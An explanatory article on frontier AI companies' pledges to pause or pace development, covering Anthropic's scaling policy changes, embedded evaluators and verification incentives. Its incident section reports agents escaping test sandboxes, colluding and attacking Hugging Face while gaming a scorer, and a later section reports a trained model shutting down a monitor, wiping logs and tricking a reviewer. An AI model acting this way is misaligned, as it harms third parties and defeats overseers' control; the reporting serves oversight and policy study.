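# Pledges by Frontier AI Companies to Pause or Pace Development, and Embedded Evaluators as a First Step

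## What pausing and pacing AI development mean

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are two of the best known. In 2026, leaders of both companies said that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, and both companies promised to let outsiders in to check on them. Proposals to slow down come in two main forms. A pause stops a defined activity, such as training or releasing models above a given capability, for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing limits how fast capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Both terms are vague unless they refer to a specific activity, because a frontier model goes through several stages before release.

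### From pretraining to release

The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Pretraining produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that no person wrote. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power. The largest training runs are experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the people running them.

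Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program. A grader, often another AI model, scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Developers use this stage to teach a model to reason at length and to work as an agent, which means taking many steps on a computer by itself. They also use it to reward conduct that fits the company's written principles. Staff then start using the model internally, sometimes months before the company releases it to customers.

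A company can slow down at any of these points. Delaying pretraining holds back a whole generation of models, since everything later builds on it. Anthropic did this in late 2026, when it moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, published in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see when the run began. Reinforcement learning is just as hard to observe. OpenAI delayed its most advanced runs after a security incident in July 2026, and the public knows this from a clause in the company's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

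Limits on internal use directly affect the speed of research because staff use the newest model to build the next one. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported in its newsletter that after the same incident, OpenAI paused the internal deployments of its forthcoming model, Astra, that did not meet new security standards. Generally, only employees notice such a restriction.

Release is the only stage that customers and rivals can observe directly, but delaying it slows research the least. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from customers from February to June 2026, while the people building its successor still had access to it. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that an early version of Mythos let them produce around four times what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports the figure,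 adds that the true gain was probably somewhat lower.

### A pause or a slower pace

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, firmly supports pacing AI development, not pausing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align their models (make them act as people intend) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm this. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, it would stop.

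Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants an actual pause. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that the United States should halt AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have development resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

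Much of this disagreement is about how long safety work needs. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that the work needs many years, far more than the American lead over China, and that a slowdown within one country therefore cannot be enough, even if American companies keep to it faithfully.

In practice, "pausing" and "pacing" can describe the same action. Amodei presented the six-week pretraining delay as pacing, while the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) called it a pause. Either word fits, since Anthropic stopped pretraining temporarily but continued other activities.

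### Who has to move first

Pledges also differ in what they require of rivals:

- A unilateral pledge is a promise that a company makes regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei's promise of September 2026 to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic is one.
- A conditional pledge binds only if a stated condition holds. Anthropic has said it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.
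- A coordinated pledge is one that several companies make together. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

A company can start a unilateral pause immediately, but Anthropic argues that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because it would mainly change who is in the lead. A company that pauses unilaterally also sets its own terms. For example, Pachocki writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is needed.

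A conditional pledge requires nothing of a company until its rivals act, and Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's as "a pledge that never has to be kept". That criticism is fair as long as no one can verify that a rival has slowed down. But Anthropic said it would help build ways to verify slowdowns, which would make the condition easier to meet.

Companies that coordinate need not fear falling behind, provided that each can tell whether the others are complying. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that anyone who continues in secret while others stop could take the lead. Amodei adds that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

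### Why speed became a safety question

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build more capable successors, which in turn speed up the next round. In the full form, no human takes part. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the field had not reached this point and might never do so. The partial form had arrived by 2026. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved roughly a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour by mid-August.

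People still supplied most of the judgement. Anthropic took moments from real research sessions and tested whether a model could propose a better next step than the researcher had. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better 64% of the time when the researcher had gone off course, but the models did better only about 20% of the time when the researcher's choice was already strong.

Faster research is a greater safety concern because the checks on it may not speed up too. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Pachocki reports that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, and good conduct in unfamiliar situations is very hard to quantify. OpenAI checks its models mainly by monitoring their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Pachocki says this is becoming less dependable as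 models improve. Small faults could also compound as models build their successors.

One counterargument is that automation speeds up safety research too. Anthropic, for example, gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing costs. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents also had a score to work towards, which much of alignment lacks. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI, but still concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring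 well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately, in closed environments without internet access. Some of them left those environments, began to work together and attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The best-known target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the agents took limited private data and a range of credentials from Hugging Face, and later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

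OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, six days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages for each other, but the leaders who dealt with the first outage in early July did not know how extensive this had become.

OpenAI asked METR to look into the agents' behaviour. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what frontier models can do on their own and reviews companies' risk assessments. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023.

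Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks. They tried to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway, and searched Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment. They joined because they expected the group's research into cheating to be useful and because they tended to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the others. None of this helped them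 pass, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting. There was so much material that they had to rely on AI to read it, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the behaviour, so the counts are estimates. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one investigator half-seriously called the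 result a "slop-vestigation". The central finding, that hundreds of agents knowingly went beyond their task together, has firmer support than the counts because it appears in the agents' own messages and reasoning and fits OpenAI's separate account.

The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei cited it and recursive self-improvement as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He fears a group of much more capable agents with the same disposition.

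### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is a member of an outside organisation who works inside an AI company for an extended period and assesses its models and safety practices. Pre-release tests are more familiar. In these, outsiders examine a finished model shortly before its launch. METR also runs such tests, and published a summary of one on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. The model that led the attack was not being prepared for release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

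METR warned of this gap in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), arguing that testing before release suits products such as medical devices, which mostly do harm once people use them widely. A powerful model can do harm earlier, if someone steals it or misuses it inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial of a broader approach, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

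Embedding goes further. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. For this they need employee-like access, which means roughly the same access to internal tools, documents and staff as the company's own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools, and let them publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Internal data and staff interviews can reveal things that no test of a finished model would. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports one example, METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving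 about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks.

An embedded evaluator can see whether a training run has started, but can tell whether it breaks a pledge only if the pledge is specific. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Pledges to slow development or to give evaluators access need to be specific too. Any pledge should make clear what exactly the company is promising, who can check it, and what will hold the company to it when keeping it becomes difficult.

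## Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready for them. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for training and releasing new models. Anthropic withdrew the pledge in February 2026. It has published every version of the policy.

### How the 2023 policy worked

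Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covered models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered then-current models, including Claude 2, which could provide some worrying information but little that a search engine could not. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tests for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

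Each level came with two kinds of safeguards. Containment measures, such as security good enough to stop criminal groups from stealing the model's weights, had to be ready before Anthropic trained the model. Deployment measures, such as defenses that had withstood attacks by expert testers, had to be ready before anyone used it, even inside the company. Anthropic would pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". "Scaling" included better algorithms as well as more computing power, so the company could not avoid a pause by getting more out of the same hardware.

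Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. The tests were supposed to give warning early, while a model was still about a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. Because the margin was larger than the gap between tests, a model should not have been able to pass the dangerous level unnoticed. If a model triggered a warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would take these steps:

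1. Pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
2. If it had, write better tests, update the policy and then resume.
3. If the model really was close to the next level, wait until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
4. If the model had already passed the level, lock down its weights immediately and decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

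The policy made little allowance for competition. Anthropic measured a model's risk against a world without other companies' language models, reasoning that a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's acceptable. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to British government proposals, Anthropic wrote that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and that the pause commitment was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

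The main weakness was that Anthropic judged its own compliance. Its staff ran the tests and interpreted the results, and a Responsible Scaling Officer reported to the board. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

### Revisions before version 3

Anthropic kept the pause commitment in its first major revision of the policy, in October 2024. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. But Anthropic loosened the testing rules. It extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the sixfold margin, because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. It also added a footnote stating that it might lower its own safeguards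 if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In that case, it would admit how high that risk was and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) also lists where the company fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance. These lapses were small, but the public knows about them only because Anthropic chose to report them.

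In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that under the 2023 policy, Anthropic should have defined ASL-4 by then. Anthropic replied that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were still missing. Anthropic had recorded the change in a changelog and a marked-up copy of the policy, which few people were likely to read.

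Also in May 2025, just before Opus 4 came out, Anthropic decided ASL-3 security did not need to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than from theft. The argument is reasonable, but the timing was awkward because Anthropic had twice eased a requirement within two months of releasing the first model it would have applied to.

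### Version 3 and the end of the unilateral pledge

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and was a complete rewrite. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter safeguards are in the industry recommendations, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

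Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The table compares the original with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | Whenever the safeguards for a model's level are not ready | Only in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals |
| What counts as safe enough | A set of required measures for each level | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
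| Preparing for a pause | Anthropic manages its finances to support one | No equivalent promise |
| Accountability | Reports to the board and the trust | The same, plus public Risk Reports, a yearly outside review of procedure and, in some cases, outside review of the reports |

The new policy weakens the pause commitment but requires more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of safety goals with dates. The company describes these as public goals on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

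In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models came out before such studies finished. Second, Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models became dangerous, but American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels by itself. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that meeting its highest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national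 security community.

Anthropic rejected the option of keeping the pause commitment but defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, because this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It argued instead that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reported.

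Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything, and others asked why any company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it dropped it. The author accepts Kaplan's logic and does not claim that the valuation caused the change. He is worried that the promise did not survive once it became a disadvantage, even though the reasoning was sound and nobody had to lie.

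The 2023 text supports the critics' view that Anthropic changed its position later rather than clarifying it. Anthropic knew about competition when it wrote the policy and explicitly refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. But the policy always allowed for revisions, and the October 2024 footnote had already made part of it depend on rivals, so it is more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew the commitment than that it broke it. By its own account in version 3, Anthropic removed the commitment before it faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful companies went ahead.

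The pledge had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says the policy led it to build the ASL-3 safeguards, which it put in place while still unsure whether its models needed them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy. But Anthropic's list of the policy's successes does not include a pause in training.

### What Anthropic promised about rivals by mid-2026

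In the July 2026 text, an appendix on competitors requires a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. This is more complicated than some readers' interpretation of version 3, which was that Anthropic would slow down only if its rivals did.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
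- **Every relevant rival is careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction and delay until it can.

In the first situation, Anthropic would slow down without any rival doing so. In the second, its rivals need good safeguards but do not have to slow down. The appendix does not require a delay in a close race where even one serious competitor has weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic used to justify the change. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

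Anthropic can still pause voluntarily. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), published in April after readers asked for clarification, added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic's conditional pledge to join a verified slowdown goes a little further, but it is an expectation, not a rule in the policy. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, Zvi similarly concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but pace development only if the whole industry did.

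### Other early promises and the incentive to race

Other companies had also made promises that depended on their rivals or on their own judgement. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI would decide which projects qualified. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to set their own thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable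 safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly.

A simple example helps explain why such promises are hard to keep. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are how much each company values each outcome, with company A's payoff first.

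| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A company that unilaterally pledges to slow down gets 0 if its rival races.

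Now suppose that both companies have promised to slow down, and A considers cheating. B detects the cheating with probability *p* and then races too, which leaves A with 1. If B does not detect it, A gets 4. The average payoff from cheating is therefore

4(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*.

Keeping the promise yields 3 and breaking it yields an average of 4 − 3*p*, so keeping it is the better choice only if *p*, the chance of detection, is greater than 1/3. The companies don't need to catch every violation, but a one-in-four chance of detection would be too low.

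The figure of one third assumes that each company cares only about its average payoff, that B keeps its promise unless it catches A, that B never accuses A falsely, and that B catches A early enough to wipe out A's lead. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If A keeps part of its lead and gets 2 after being caught, cheating has an average payoff of 4 − 2*p*, and *p* must be greater than 1/2 for honesty to be better. If A gets 3 or more after being caught, no probability of detection short of certainty makes honesty strictly better. A fine that reduced A's payoff after being caught to 0 would lower the required probability of detection to just above 1/4.

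The companies might also prefer a joint slowdown to winning, perhaps because the winner of a reckless race could lose control of its own AI. Suppose that racing alone has a payoff of only 2. If A expects B to slow, A now does best by slowing too. But if A expects B to race, racing is still better, since it has a payoff of 1 and slowing has a payoff of 0. If *q* is the probability that B slows, A's average payoff is 3*q* from slowing and 1 + *q* from racing, so A should slow only if *q* is greater than 1/2. Verification then mainly gives each company enough confidence in the other to slow down. Without it, two companies that both sincerely want to slow down could still end up racing.

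Anthropic argued for version 3 on the grounds of the world's safety, whereas the companies in the example act out of self-interest. Both motives lead a company to refuse to pause alone, so outsiders cannot tell from the refusal which motive the company had.

### The acceleration threshold of November 2026

By late 2026 Anthropic had to apply the new policy to AI that automates AI research, the risk that had led its chief executive to call for slower progress. Anthropic counts the policy's threshold for this risk as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, as long as automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

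Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the rate has doubled if the company achieves roughly that in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

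In July 2026 Anthropic made this threshold harder to meet. Previously it had compared progress only with what it would have expected without significant help from AI. Now progress also has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it had seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. Progress would not meet the threshold if AI tools merely made up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic said that it wanted to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that this had proved difficult to define.

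Even so, Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the prospectus for the company's share sale. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on how fast it was progressing overall and on the models it expected to build, not on the behaviour of the models it already had. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the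 company's research is heading.

METR had estimated a few days earlier that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that the threshold had already been crossed. But outsiders cannot easily check a decision that rests on forecasts. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when it expected that acceleration.

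Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to several measures:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems
- assess Claude's alignment systematically, including by examining its internal workings
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined
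- report on this work in its Risk Reports, with review by at least one outside expert.

Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed the jailbreak goal on 6 October. The outside review could make the biggest difference. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, reviewers must receive a nearly complete version and publish their assessment. However, the rule applies only to models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold, and as of November it had not named one.

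The decision did not oblige Anthropic to pause or slow down. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) barred Anthropic from training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and dramatic acceleration of AI research was one of the thresholds that called for stronger safeguards. The new policy required a delay only if Anthropic had a clear lead or all its relevant rivals had strong safeguards. A clear lead would have been hard to show, since Zvi reports that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. The training-run postponement that Amodei announced at the end of November was therefore voluntary.

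Anthropic wrote on 10 November that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was also considering another revision, this time to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The company did not expect that Claude could safely design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

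## The July 2026 staff letter and Amodei's three-step plan

Five months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help make a joint slowdown possible. The July 2026 version of their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,171 signatures.

### What the staff asked for

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control the resulting systems, so society may need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the technical and political tools to slow the whole frontier. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

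The staff who signed the July 2026 letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this made it much easier to sign. Signers only had to agree that the world should prepare, and the drafters avoided both the word "pause" and a full description of the dangers.

Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's Pachocki and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Zvi quotes a 28 July tally of 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, including DeepMind. These were 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of their employees, based on staff numbers on LinkedIn. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. SpaceX, which runs Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was notably absent from the signatories.

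Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, though OpenAI spoke of a need for pacing "at some point in the future". The signatories' personal comments differed widely on urgency. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down a deadly race in order to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, considered US support essential to the liberties of the free world. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many insiders wanted the ability to slow down, but only weak evidence that they wanted to use it in July.

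### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that companies had to start improving their models more slowly. Anthropic was already under pressure from its own staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned that week and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

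Amodei's own two reasons were recursive self-improvement, which he thought had drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

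Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei does not explain how he arrived at this forecast, and that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. Both points are fair. The incident is evidence of what the agents would do, but not much evidence of when such agents will be able to hijack the internet. However, Amodei also relies on a broader pattern of similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wants every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

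His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

| Step | Who has to act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier company | Give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democracies, with government support | Agree on safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Seek agreements whose compliance they can verify |

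Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and called on governments to require the same of its rivals.

The second step would limit the speed of development directly. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives an example of how this might work. If a model could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that it met agreed alignment standards before training it further or releasing it. Amodei also suggested limits on training compute, the kinds of training runs companies do and the use of AI to improve AI. He acknowledged that companies might need government mediation or an exemption from competition law to make such agreements.

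Nolan reports that Amodei would begin the third step with deals that benefit every government, for example a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons. Such a ban could build trust between governments but would not slow AI development.

In a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes, Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier companies, rather than voluntary promises, the most effective way to pace development, because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. Training would continue under pacing, and he expects progress to "still seem fast". Companies would take "adequate time" to make their models safe, but that phrase doesn't specify how long, so people who agree with it could still disagree about almost any particular delay.

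### What the extra time would be for

Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, lists the four kinds of work for which Amodei would use an extra year or two:

- operational excellence, which includes monitoring agents, isolating them properly during tests and fixing faults in training data and environments
- alignment, or training models to behave as people intend
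- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- testing, which becomes harder as models get better at appearing aligned while hiding problems.

OpenAI's slow response in July shows why the first item matters. A company can fix such failures without a scientific breakthrough. Alignment and interpretability are more open-ended, so it is much less clear that two years would be enough. Amodei also wants to give society time to decide how to use the technology.

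Brittney Ball objects that all four kinds of work mainly inform the company rather than the people who rely on its products. Her example is an Anthropic experiment, published on 1 September, in which researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 environments vulnerable to cheating. They then gave it a hard proof to write while a monitor watched for a particular cheat. The model tried to shut down the monitor, wipe its log and trick an automated reviewer into approving commands that the reviewer had blocked. It tried to get around the controls in 38% of sessions with one prompt and 86% with a more aggressive one. Before this training, the figures were 0% and 2%, so the experiment does not show that Anthropic's ordinary models behave this way.

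Two weeks later, the security instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, still warned users only about attacks by outsiders. Anthropic had published the experiment, but on a research blog that few customers read. This is a reason to publish more clearly while pacing development, rather than to develop AI faster.

### How rivals and governments responded

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that companies needed to pace frontier development. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman, Elon Musk back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's warning* quotes him as calling independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea, and we will do the same". In late July he had already said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

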